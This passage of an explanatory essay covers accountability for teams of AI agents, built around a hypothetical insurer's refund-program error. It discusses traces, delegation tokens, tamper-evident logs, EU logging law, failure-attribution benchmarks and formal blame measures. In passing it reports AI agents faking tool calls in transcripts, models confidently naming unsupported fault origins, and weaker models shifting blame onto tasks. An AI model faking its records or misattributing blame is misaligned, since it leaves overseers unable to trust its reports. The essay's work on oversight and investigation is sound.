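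The main objection is that the name becomes a formality. In Britain, for example, firms must certify every year that staff in certain roles below senior manager are fit for them, and large firms carry out thousands of these assessments. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents to a consultation described the certificate as a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. Many respondents were firms that bear the cost, so they had a reason to play down its value. But the government accepted much of the criticism and plans to remove the certificate from statute, while keeping individual accountability for senior managers.

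Named owners could also become a formality. If a firm starts 40 AI tasks a day and lists the same manager as the owner of all of them, its records show an owner but nobody is watching the work. Some respondents raised a related worry that cutting too many senior management posts would put a disproportionate burden on the managers who remained. An overloaded owner could end up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for work that no single person could have followed.

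The rule still seems worth having for work that can cause real harm after the team has gone, if the firm limits how many tasks one person owns and gives the owner the power to stop the program. The standard should also be achievable. Senior managers in Britain must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, but they don't have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. An owner who worked out 30 refunds by hand in the first week would have met that kind of standard, even if the sample had happened to miss the error.

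The owner will sometimes leave too. Until a successor accepts the task, it should fall to the owner's manager, who then has a good reason to find a replacement quickly. A firm can easily check whether its owners are doing their job by picking a running program at random, asking its owner which problems are still open, and having them show that they can switch it off.

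## What must be recorded while the team is working?

A named owner can explain a task only if somebody recorded the work at the time. On day 90 of the refund case, the insurer cannot question the six subagents. People also forget, and the contract engineer probably couldn't remember which of the 1,400 lines took up most of the 12 minutes.

An investigator will need to know who was in the team and when, which model version and instructions each AI agent had, and who authorised each action. They will also need to know what information each member had, what the member did with it, and who approved the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep records that firms could easily overlook: a history of changes to the model and the software around it, and details of each tool's state before, during and after use. Rerunning the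 job also requires the exact settings, such as the random seed.

Ordinary system logs cover inputs, outputs and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that they should also cover changes of authority, when a person checked the work, and who owned the final decision. At the insurer, the logs would then include the product manager's move to another post.

Suppose one of the insurer's own subagents wrote the wrong rule. A useful record of that single action might contain the following.

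| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which member acted? | Subagent 3, run by the insurer, in the team from 10:02 to 10:31 |
| Which member started it? | The orchestrator |
| Which model and instructions did it have? | Exact model version and settings; version 4 of its standing instructions |
| Who authorised the work? | The product manager, order 212, with permission to edit the refund program but not to release it |
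| What information did it receive? | The orchestrator's message, in full; the old refund program |
| What did it do? | Wrote lines 310 to 342 of the new program at 10:14:07 |
| What was the result? | File saved without an error |
| Who approved it? | The contract engineer, after a 12-minute review; the staff engineer, for release |

The row on information would probably help the insurer most, because it shows whether the orchestrator's message already contained the wrong rule or left the rule open. The row doesn't include the customers' contracts, so if the message left the rule open, the orchestrator had asked for a rule without supplying the documents that define it.

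### How a trace fits together

Most traces consist of spans. A span records one operation, with a start time, an end time and an identifier. It also carries the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, the software opens a span for the subagent with the orchestrator's span as its parent. When the subagent edits a file, the edit gets its own span, with the subagent's span as its parent. An investigator can start from the edit and follow the parent identifiers up to the original request.

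OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for these records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an AI agent, running one, running a workflow and using a tool. The conventions are still in development and may change. Honeycomb, a company whose software displays such traces, requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and the type of operation. It also tells users to give every AI agent in a workflow a unique name. Without unique names, an AI agent that joins the team later may have the same name as an earlier one.

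Nested spans show that the orchestrator started the subagent, but not which of them introduced the wrong rule. They also identify the software that ran but not who authorised it, as TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out. TraeAI's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, a course page, explains that recording the content of messages is optional. A firm can therefore follow the conventions and still have no record of what the agents told one another, only of which agent started which.

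### How much detail does an investigator need?

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested what happens when a trace lacks that content. They generated 312 traces of a simple job in which an AI system had to update one record and check the result. In 216 of the traces, they planted a fault by making one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. The later steps worked properly on the wrong record, and the final check failed. The refund error also caused harm some time after a member introduced it, although in that case the test passed.

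Five AI models then read the traces and tried to identify the step where the fault began. With the full trace, they succeeded in 33.8 to 97.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. With only generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry's format, no model succeeded in more than 0.5 percent of cases, although all five could still tell almost perfectly whether a job had failed. In 99 percent of the faulty cases, they picked the update to the wrong record, which was only a symptom.

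This is a little unfair to OpenTelemetry, because Zhu and Pu used a conservative set of fields and firms can choose to record more. The design of the experiment also partly explains why accuracy fell to zero when they removed the record of what each component had chosen. The faulty traces came in pairs that differed only in where the fault began. Without the record of choices, the two traces in a pair were identical, so no reader could have got more than half of them right. Firms still have to record what each member decided, because they cannot work that out later from the damage.

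Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models would decline to answer when a trace was not enough to identify the origin. With sparse traces, no model gave an unsupported answer. With detailed but ambiguous traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5 percent. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate to 38.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference to the other two. If the insurer asks an AI model to read a long trace with a gap, the model may well blame the wrong member.

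The faults in that experiment were artificial. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that arose naturally when three AI systems worked on research and programming tasks. Experts marked the component and the step responsible for each failure. An AI system that could search the full trace named the right component in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent. When it could see only what each component had produced, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. The 76 percent gain that Chen and colleagues report for steps is a relative increase, equal to 13 percentage points.

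Most of that gain came from the inputs. Without them, the system found the right step in 19 percent of cases, even though it still had the description of the team and its tools. Early mistakes were harder to find. In one of the three systems, which has a central orchestrator, the success rate was 8 percent for errors in the first third of the job and 52 percent for errors in the last third. If the orchestrator misunderstands the request at the start, that error may be the hardest to trace.

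Even a complete trace therefore leaves the investigator a lot of work. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models did no better when Zhu and Pu gave them 218 of the same traces. The newer models found the right step in 10 to 24 percent of cases, though Zhu and Pu had shortened the longest inputs. When the content was removed from the traces, the models never found the right step. The experts had also disagreed at first about some of the answers, so nobody should expect perfect scores.

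Chen and colleagues' labelling rule is another reason to record what people do. If a later member was responsible for catching an error and missed it, Chen and colleagues treat that member's step as decisive. The refund failure could then be attributed to the contract engineer, whose review would not appear in a trace that covered only the AI agents.

### Who authorised the action?

Programs usually gain access to a database by presenting an access token, a digital pass signed by a trusted server. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, lets a token carry a delegation chain. The product manager logs in and receives a token in the manager's name. The orchestrator presents this token to the server, along with proof of its own identity, and gets a new one that names the manager as the subject and the orchestrator as the "actor". When a subagent takes over, the server issues a third token that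 lists the subagent as the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the orchestrator as the previous one. The refund database checks the server's signature and can log the whole chain.

Such a log proves only that the server recognised the subagent as acting for the manager at that moment. Because a token normally grants a general permission for a period, the manager may not have wanted this particular change, or even known that the subagent existed.

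The earlier links in the chain are also less reliable than they look. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard treats previous actors as information only and doesn't define how to preserve or check the path. Another proposal, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, says that unless each earlier step left its own signed evidence, anyone reading the chain has to trust the latest server to have copied it faithfully. This matters most when the chain passes from one firm to another. If the contracting firm's server issued the last token, the insurer would depend on that firm for the names of everyone before it. Prasad and colleagues propose six versions of a stronger chain, some of which disclose only part of the path, so a supplier could keep some of its subcontractors confidential. Their proposal was still a draft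 in June 2026.

The traces also stop at the boundary between firms. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when several AI agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that organisations have no shared way to combine their evidence. Srinivasan would require firms to log every handover between AI agents, including the instructions, the output and the acting agent's developer. She warns that even a perfect log needs a reliable way to identify each agent, which is difficult when firms can copy and update agents.

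The insurer could have protected itself without waiting for a standard. Besides keeping its own copies of the orchestrator's messages, it could have asked the contracting firm to use the same trace identifier and to hand over its logs when the job ended.

### Has someone altered the record?

Programmers usually store code in Git, a system that saves each change as a "commit" with an author's name, but anyone can type someone else's name. A signature is stronger evidence. Software computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs it with the engineer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this code. The signature doesn't show that the key's owner wrote or read the code.

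In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that links a commit to the work behind it. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases. Their record lists each AI session that affected the commit, with a fingerprint of the session's log, and must name an accountable owner. It can also list the reviewers and show both the model requested and the model that ran, which would help if a subagent had switched models during the job. A release system could refuse any commit that lacked a valid record.

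Kainan and Hershman describe the design but report no results from using it. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove the record is complete or true. Their sample record names the same person as owner and sole reviewer, so its signature would be valid even though no second person had checked the code. The fields for the reviewer, the model and the parent session are optional, but an investigator would want all three.

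A firm can protect a whole log by including in each entry the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41, so they must rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Someone who controls the whole log can do that in seconds. The firm should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, perhaps every hour. If anyone later rewrites the earlier entries, the log will no longer match the fingerprint the auditor holds.

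The links show whether someone has altered the log, but they can't restore what someone has deleted. If the contracting firm had used such a log, the auditor would still have the log's fingerprints on day 90. The auditor could use them to prove that the log had existed and to check whether a surviving copy was genuine, but nobody could reconstruct the messages from them.

A linked log also preserves false entries along with true ones. Kainan and Hershman report that, in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, an independent review found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The recorder should therefore sit where an AI agent cannot edit it. It could, for example, go on the connection between the agent and its model, as Chen and colleagues did to collect their traces.

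### One key for the whole team

Shared credentials can make all of these records much less useful. If the six subagents and two engineers all used one key to the insurer's systems, the database would log every change under the same identity. A token could not identify the actor, and a signature would show only that one of the eight members had signed. Linking the entries would still protect the log, but the log would not show which member made each change.

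An investigator might work out who made a change by matching the times in the database with those in the traces. That works if only one member was active, but subagents often work in parallel, and several may have made changes within the same second. Shared keys also hurt people who did nothing wrong, because the staff engineer would have no good way to show that a subagent had made an edit. The insurer should give every subagent its own key and never let an AI agent commit code under an engineer's name.

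### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance. Under the main rule, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers, the firms that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (activeMind.legal's *Article 19*). Under the same article, financial institutions keep these logs with their other regulatory records. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the firms that use the system, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

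None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

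A six-month minimum would have saved the contracting firm's logs, since the insurer found the error after 90 days. But the Act probably would not have covered the refund job, even if the Act's logging duties had been in force. Writing a refund program is not one of the uses the Act lists, and the finished program may apply fixed rules without AI.

The Act also leaves firms to decide most of what to record, and appliedAI Institute notes that it gives no specific guidance on this. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to show that effective human oversight was possible. A log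 with only the word "approved" beside the staff engineer's name would be an example.

European financial law has stricter rules for naming who is responsible. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation of 2014, investment firms must report their transactions to a regulator by the end of the next working day. When the firm itself made the investment decision, the report must identify the person or algorithm responsible. It must also identify who or what was responsible for carrying out the trade. If several people made the decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. The firm gives each algorithm its own code, which it must use consistently and may not reassign.

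This rule was written for trading programs with a stable identity, so it would fit a team of AI agents imperfectly. A code for the algorithm doesn't show which instance acted or what instructions it had, and one field for the decision-maker could hide the contributions of six subagents. Still, the firm has to name someone or something before it knows whether the trade will go wrong, and the regulator gets a copy that the firm can't secretly change. The insurer could similarly send its auditor the name of the person responsible for each release.

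### Privacy and cost

A trace that could explain the refund error would also contain customers' details and show how the engineers spent their day. European data protection law allows firms to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) faced this problem when it set up logging for its AI product. Its logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw the AI's work. Adding names would have required changes to its login and logging systems and might have conflicted with privacy. The AI Act requires such names only for remote biometric systems, so many firms can choose how much to record about individuals.

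Employers also have to be open about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's personal messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring. As long as it tells the engineer beforehand, the insurer can reasonably record how long a review took and which files the engineer opened, but it does not need to record every keystroke.

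Some of the conflict has a technical solution. A firm can keep personal details in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the linked log, so that it can delete a customer's details without breaking the links. It should add random data before computing each fingerprint, because otherwise someone could identify a customer by trying likely account numbers. Ezell and colleagues suggest sharing redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and fuller ones with investigators who need them.

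Storage cost is a weaker reason for deleting logs, at least for text. Logs of full inputs grow quickly because software often resends the whole history with each call to the model. But if the orchestrator and six subagents each made 200 calls averaging 400 kilobytes of text, the total would be 560 megabytes, which would cost between one and two cents a month to store at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte. A firm that ran 40 such jobs a day and kept all the logs would be paying less than $200 a month after a year. Protecting and searching the logs will probably cost far more than storing them.

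The insurer shouldn't rely on its AI suppliers to keep the records either. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period, extended after an incident, and longer storage from the start for riskier work, such as financial decisions. For the refund program, the insurer could keep full traces for a year, long enough for every annual policy to come up for renewal. It could then delete most of the personal data but keep the messages between members, the authorisations and the sign-offs for as long as a customer could sue.

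## Can software find the member whose error caused the failure?

The trace of the refund job could easily run to more than a thousand steps, and an investigator might need days to read it. Researchers are trying to automate this work. In failure attribution, a program, usually an AI model that reads the trace, identifies the member and the step that caused a task to fail.

### Defining the decisive error

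Most of this research takes its definition of a decisive error from Who&When, a benchmark (a shared set of test cases) that appeared in May 2025. A member's action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps kept the same and the later steps allowed to adjust.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, put this in symbols. Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and τ(i,t) is the same run with the action of member i at step t corrected. For a failed run,

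Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and Δ(i,t) = 0 otherwise.

A run can contain several decisive errors. By convention, the root cause is the earliest one, the pair (i,t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i,t) = 1.

Suppose the orchestrator's message in the refund case was sound. Correcting the rule, the test, the review or the sign-off could have turned the failure into a success. The rule came first, so under the definition the subagent that wrote it is the member whose error caused the failure.

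A rule that selects the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task never identifies a reviewer who missed someone else's mistake. If catching the mistake would have saved the task, so would not making it, and the mistake always comes before the review. This suits a programmer who wants to repair a system at the source. Chen and colleagues' labelling rule could instead identify the contract engineer, so two tools could each follow their own rule perfectly and identify different members.

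Even the earliest error can be hard to place. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which a team broke a condition about a five-minute walk. The orchestrator had noted the condition at step 14, but the AI web-search agent did not apply it at step 16. It is unclear whether the orchestrator failed to pass the condition on properly or the search agent overlooked it.

### From 14 percent to about half

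Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the failures come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent put together, and 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. Three experts spent more than 80 hours in total labelling the failures and settled the uncertain cases together. The best methods in 2025 named the right AI agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still get the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

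*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results of 2026. Its method uses a model to map which steps relied on which earlier results. It then marks the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows their sources and effects through the map, and picks the decisive error. In one failure, a team had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One AI agent retrieved the right table, but a second overlooked *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and used the film just below it. The team answered five instead of six. Both the method and the experts picked the second agent's comparison as the decisive error.

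Deng and colleagues' method, running on the model GLM-5.2, identified the right AI agent in 72.3 percent of Who&When's failures and the exact step in 52.7 percent. When they gave the same model the whole trace and asked it where the error was, it identified the agent in 62.5 percent and the step in 17.9 percent. Most of the progress on identifying steps since 2025 therefore seems to come from better procedures rather than newer models. The simpler approach was nearly as good at finding the right part of the trace, coming within three steps of the error in 68.5 percent of cases, against 71.7 percent for the full method.

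Two other methods also name the right AI agent more often than the exact step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a filter to remove irrelevant detail before a model reads the trace, and reports 72.3 percent accuracy for agents and 50.0 percent for steps. Wang and colleagues named the right agent about 77 percent of the time, but found the exact step in only 29.3 percent of the Magentic-One failures. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the step using a model's internal states as it processes the trace. Its accuracy on exact steps was higher than that of the strongest rival they tested, by 5.65 percentage points for the automatically built teams and 9.19 for Magentic-One.

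Disagreement among experts also holds these scores down. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked 289 failed runs differed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how to do the task. One might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper argues that AI models did badly on Who&When mainly because it accepts only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but Deng and colleagues nearly tripled GLM-5.2's score on steps, measured against the same answer key, so the early methods must also have been missing a lot.

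### Failures made to order

A set of 184 failures is too small to train software on or to compare methods precisely. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, produced 12,326 failed runs by planting the errors themselves. They replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, added an instruction to the AI agent's prompt that made it commit an error, and let the run continue. The benchmark's data page, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 kinds of error, including wrong numbers, giving up too early and relying too much on other AI agents. The steps before the planted error had led to success in the original run, so the error probably caused the failure, and experts don't have to guess where the failure began.

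On 300 text-based runs from this benchmark, Deng and colleagues found the exact step where the error occurred 80.3 percent of the time with GLM-5.2. But the same model scored 69.7 percent when they only gave it the whole trace, compared with 17.9 percent on Who&When. The planted errors must be much easier to find than the mistakes in Who&When.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that counts words in one step at a time and cannot compare a step with the rest of the run. For example, it cannot check a claim that a book is ready to be placed, which is wrong only if the AI agent hasn't found the book. The classifier still picked the planted error in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2 percent of 3,276 runs of another, evidently because the planted errors had a recognisable style. GPT-4.1, which read the whole trace, picked the planted error in 58.8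 percent of the first system's runs.

The first system also contained an accidental clue. The AI agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning identified the error 99.7 percent of the time. Xu and Gao trained small models on the benchmark's labels, and these models scored almost perfectly. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

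This does not invalidate the 80.3 percent, because only two of the benchmark's eight text-based systems record reasoning, and Deng and colleagues did not train on its labels. The audit is a stronger warning about tools trained on planted errors, because a buyer could not tell from the score whether the tool checks the work or detects signs of planting. Xu and Gao also tested a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A word-counting classifier found 65.7 percent of the planted errors but only 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the planted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones. The two kinds of failure came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference. An insurer should still ask how a tool performs on natural failures, because the wrong refund rule was a natural error.

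### Failures without a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked how often a failure has a decisive step. They used τ-bench, in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. They replayed each failed run and looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Such a step existed in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1 percent. The share was nearly 40 percent in airline tasks and about 2 percent in shop tasks.

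In most of the other failures, the AI agent stopped too early or passed the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end, so a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. On the failures that replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. In Who&When, by contrast, decisive errors tend to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026). Anyone who quotes a score should therefore say how well a fixed guess about position would have done.

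Naagarajan and Streif's test is stricter than Who&When's, because a step meets it only if that step put success out of reach. If an AI agent gives up while success is still possible, no step meets the test, even though replacing "give up" with the right next action might well have turned the failure into a success. The failures outside the 11.1 percent may therefore still have identifiable causes. Their AI agents were also weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, and more capable ones may fail in other ways.

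The stricter test could give yet another answer in the refund case. A wrong rule in an unreleased program is harmless, and anyone can still correct it. Overcharging became unavoidable only with the release, which the staff engineer approved.

### Testing a suspected cause

Calling an error decisive is a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Most attribution tools have a model infer that outcome from the trace instead of running the alternative. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They propose restoring the run to a moment before the failure, changing only the suspected cause in what the AI agent sees, and letting the run continue.

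An experiment with AI agents is relevant to teams whose members inherit one another's work. The agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9 percent when each started from a correct copy, but only 36.5 percent when each started from the program as its predecessors had left it. An investigator who looked only at the later agents would have blamed them for some failures that began earlier.

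A restored run can differ from the original if the snapshot leaves something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points and restarted it from each one, with tools that failed at random 5 percent of the time. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but at 9 of the 24 points they behaved differently from the original run. When the tools failed 20 percent of the time, the copies differed from the original at 20 points. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, the copies matched the original at all 24 points. The task's final result never changed, so an investigator who compared only results would have missed the problem.

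If the insurer still had the old model and settings, it could rerun the subagent that wrote the rule, 20 times with the orchestrator's original message and 20 times with a clearer one. If the wrong rule appeared 15 times with the original message and once with the clearer one, the original message very probably contributed to the error. Comparing rates works even when a model gives different answers to the same request, as models run by an outside supplier often do.

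### When the suspects include people and documents

All of these methods can name only steps that appear in the trace. *TRACE* (2026) includes a case in which the fault lies in an instruction file for paying suppliers. The file gives the limit for the ordinary process as $50,000, but the current limit is $25,000. An AI agent follows the file and sends a $45,000 invoice through the ordinary process. Naming the agent's step would be accurate but almost useless, because the next agent would do the same until someone corrected the file.

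The task itself may also be defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that GPT-5.2 Codex, when it could run the code, distinguished defective tasks from AI agents' mistakes almost as consistently as people did. Weaker models too often blamed the task and gave plausible defences of the agent. A firm that used a weak model to investigate its own AI agents might therefore wrongly blame its instructions for the agents' mistakes.

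*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has a model read a description of the whole system and list every component where a failure could begin, including AI agents, software, hardware and people. Each AI agent then reviews its own conduct and what it saw of the others, and votes privately for one or more components it suspects. The method combines the votes into a verdict.

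The original design also let the AI agents read one another's reviews and question each other before voting. This made the results worse, because the agents tended to settle on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Without these two stages, the method beat a single model reading the whole record in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points. Accident investigators have a similar reason to interview witnesses separately.

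Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the method on Who&When and on their own benchmark, BLAME, which covers a twelve-agent trading system and a team that uses a robot to help children learn to walk. Some of the faults they planted were mistakes by human members. At the insurer, the method's list could include both the contract engineer and the staff engineer, whom a method limited to the AI agents' steps would leave out.

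Only the AI agents vote, so the two engineers could be named without having a say, although they might know about a deadline or a conversation that no log contains. The contracting firm could also object that the insurer's orchestrator and four subagents would outnumber its two subagents. The method can hold a vote on an archived session, so deleting an AI agent doesn't necessarily prevent a vote, but the contracting firm erased its logs.

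### From a cause to a finding of fault

These tools are already good enough to help with debugging. If a tool points to the wrong step, a programmer loses a few minutes and looks nearby, where the real error often is. Deng and colleagues also fed their diagnoses into a system that improves the instructions given to AI agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without the diagnoses. For the refund program, a tool could give the insurer's staff a short list of suspect steps to check against the customers' contracts.

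Using the same output to recover money or discipline someone is much riskier. The method's 52.7 percent success rate at finding the exact step is an average over research tasks with an agreed answer key. It is weak evidence that the tool is right about one insurer's refund program, even though it may appear to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". The contracting firm could reasonably ask for a rerun that tests the claim, and for the other steps the tool considered.

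Even a correct label leaves out most of what fault depends on. A correct action by the subagent that wrote the rule would have prevented the overcharging, but the subagent may have followed its instructions as well as anyone could without seeing the contracts. To judge the contract engineer, an investigator has to ask how much time the insurer allowed and what the engineer had agreed to check. The answers may be outside the trace, in a contract or a manager's email.

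Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises firms to keep decisions about causes under human control and to assign responsibility only where someone had control. Under this advice, the insurer would treat the tool's answer as a hypothesis and let both engineers see the evidence and reply before anyone decides who was at fault.

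## How should blame be divided, and how do people divide it?

Suppose an investigation has established four failures in the refund case: the wrong rule, the test that repeated it, the 12-minute review and the staff engineer's sign-off. Suppose too that correcting any one of them would have prevented the overcharging. Under the earliest-error convention, the subagent that wrote the rule would bear all the blame. The insurer needs another method to divide the $120,000 loss among all four members.

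### The refund case in numbers

Under the usual legal test of causation, a person's act counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that act. All four failures meet that test, so it gives no way to rank them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure causes by degree. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered. Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility as

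1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the voter's act critical. Each supporter has a degree of 1 after the 6–5 win and 1/6 after the 11–0 win. In the refund case k is zero for all four members, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 4, so they cannot serve as shares of a bill, but they do tell the insurer that it had four separate chances to prevent the loss with a single correction.

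The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. If the four failures are corrected one at a time in random order, the first correction prevents the whole loss and the others add nothing. Each member comes first in a quarter of the possible orders, so each bears a quarter of the loss, or $30,000. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend this method on the grounds that it is the only one that distributes all of the group's blame, doesn't depend on members' names, and never lowers a member's share when that member's contribution to every possible subgroup rises.

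Leaving the other failures aside, suppose that two subagents wrote separate parts of the rule, and that each independently made a mistake that would have caused the same overcharge by itself. The "but for" test clears both subagents, because correcting either mistake would have left the other in place. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this absurd result. Correcting one mistake would make the other critical, so k is 1 and each subagent has a degree of responsibility of one half. The Shapley value also gives each a half, or $60,000.

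The numbers become harder to defend when the test, the review and the sign-off are included again. Each of those could still have stopped the release alone, so each has a degree of 1, while the two subagents that wrote the rule have one half each. The Shapley shares are now $36,000 each for the test, the review and the sign-off, but only $6,000 for each subagent that got the rule wrong. (If the five failures are corrected one at a time, correcting a subagent's mistake prevents the loss only when it comes second, right after the other subagent's, which happens in one order in 20.) Few people would accept that a subagent deserves so little blame because a colleague made a mistake too.

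The result also depends on whom the insurer counts. If, in the original example of four failures, the contracting firm ran the subagent that wrote the rule and the insurer answers for the rest, the firm pays $30,000 when the loss is divided among four members and $60,000 when it is divided between two companies. Adding a fifth person who also approved the release without reading the code would cut each member's share to $24,000, so an organisation could reduce the blame on each of its staff by having more people approve a release.

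Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that under the Shapley value a member can get more blame for doing better. Suppose only the rule and the test count, so each subagent bears $60,000. Now suppose the testing subagent had patched the program, cutting the loss to $90,000, but the patch would have done $50,000 of damage if the rule had been correct. The testing subagent's share rises to $70,000, because the calculation includes the damage the patch would have done with a correct rule. Scoring each member by the "but for" test avoids this problem, but the total blame can then exceed the harm. For the original four failures, it would charge each member the full $120,000.

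### Why a causal share is not yet blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and nobody knows which one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

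Suppose the staff engineer thought there was a 5 percent chance that the program contained a serious error. If the engineer's refusal was the only thing that could still have stopped the release, the engineer's degree of blame is 0.05. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that a measure based on a person's own beliefs is subjective, and such a measure would excuse anyone who never thought about errors. Chockler and Halpern therefore also allow blame to be based on what the person should have known. If the log showed that the review took 12 minutes, and a sensible engineer would then have put the chance of an error at 50 percent, the degree of blame is 0.5.

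Control matters too. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce a person's blame when acting differently would have been costly. Friedenberg and Halpern give the formula as

d × (N − c)/N,

where d is how much a better act would have lowered the chance of harm, c is its extra cost, and N sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose a proper review would have cut the chance of overcharging by 20 percentage points, and N is 100. If the review would merely have taken up the contract engineer's afternoon, at a cost of 10, the blame is 0.18. If it would probably have cost the engineer the contract, and that counts as 90, the blame is 0.02.

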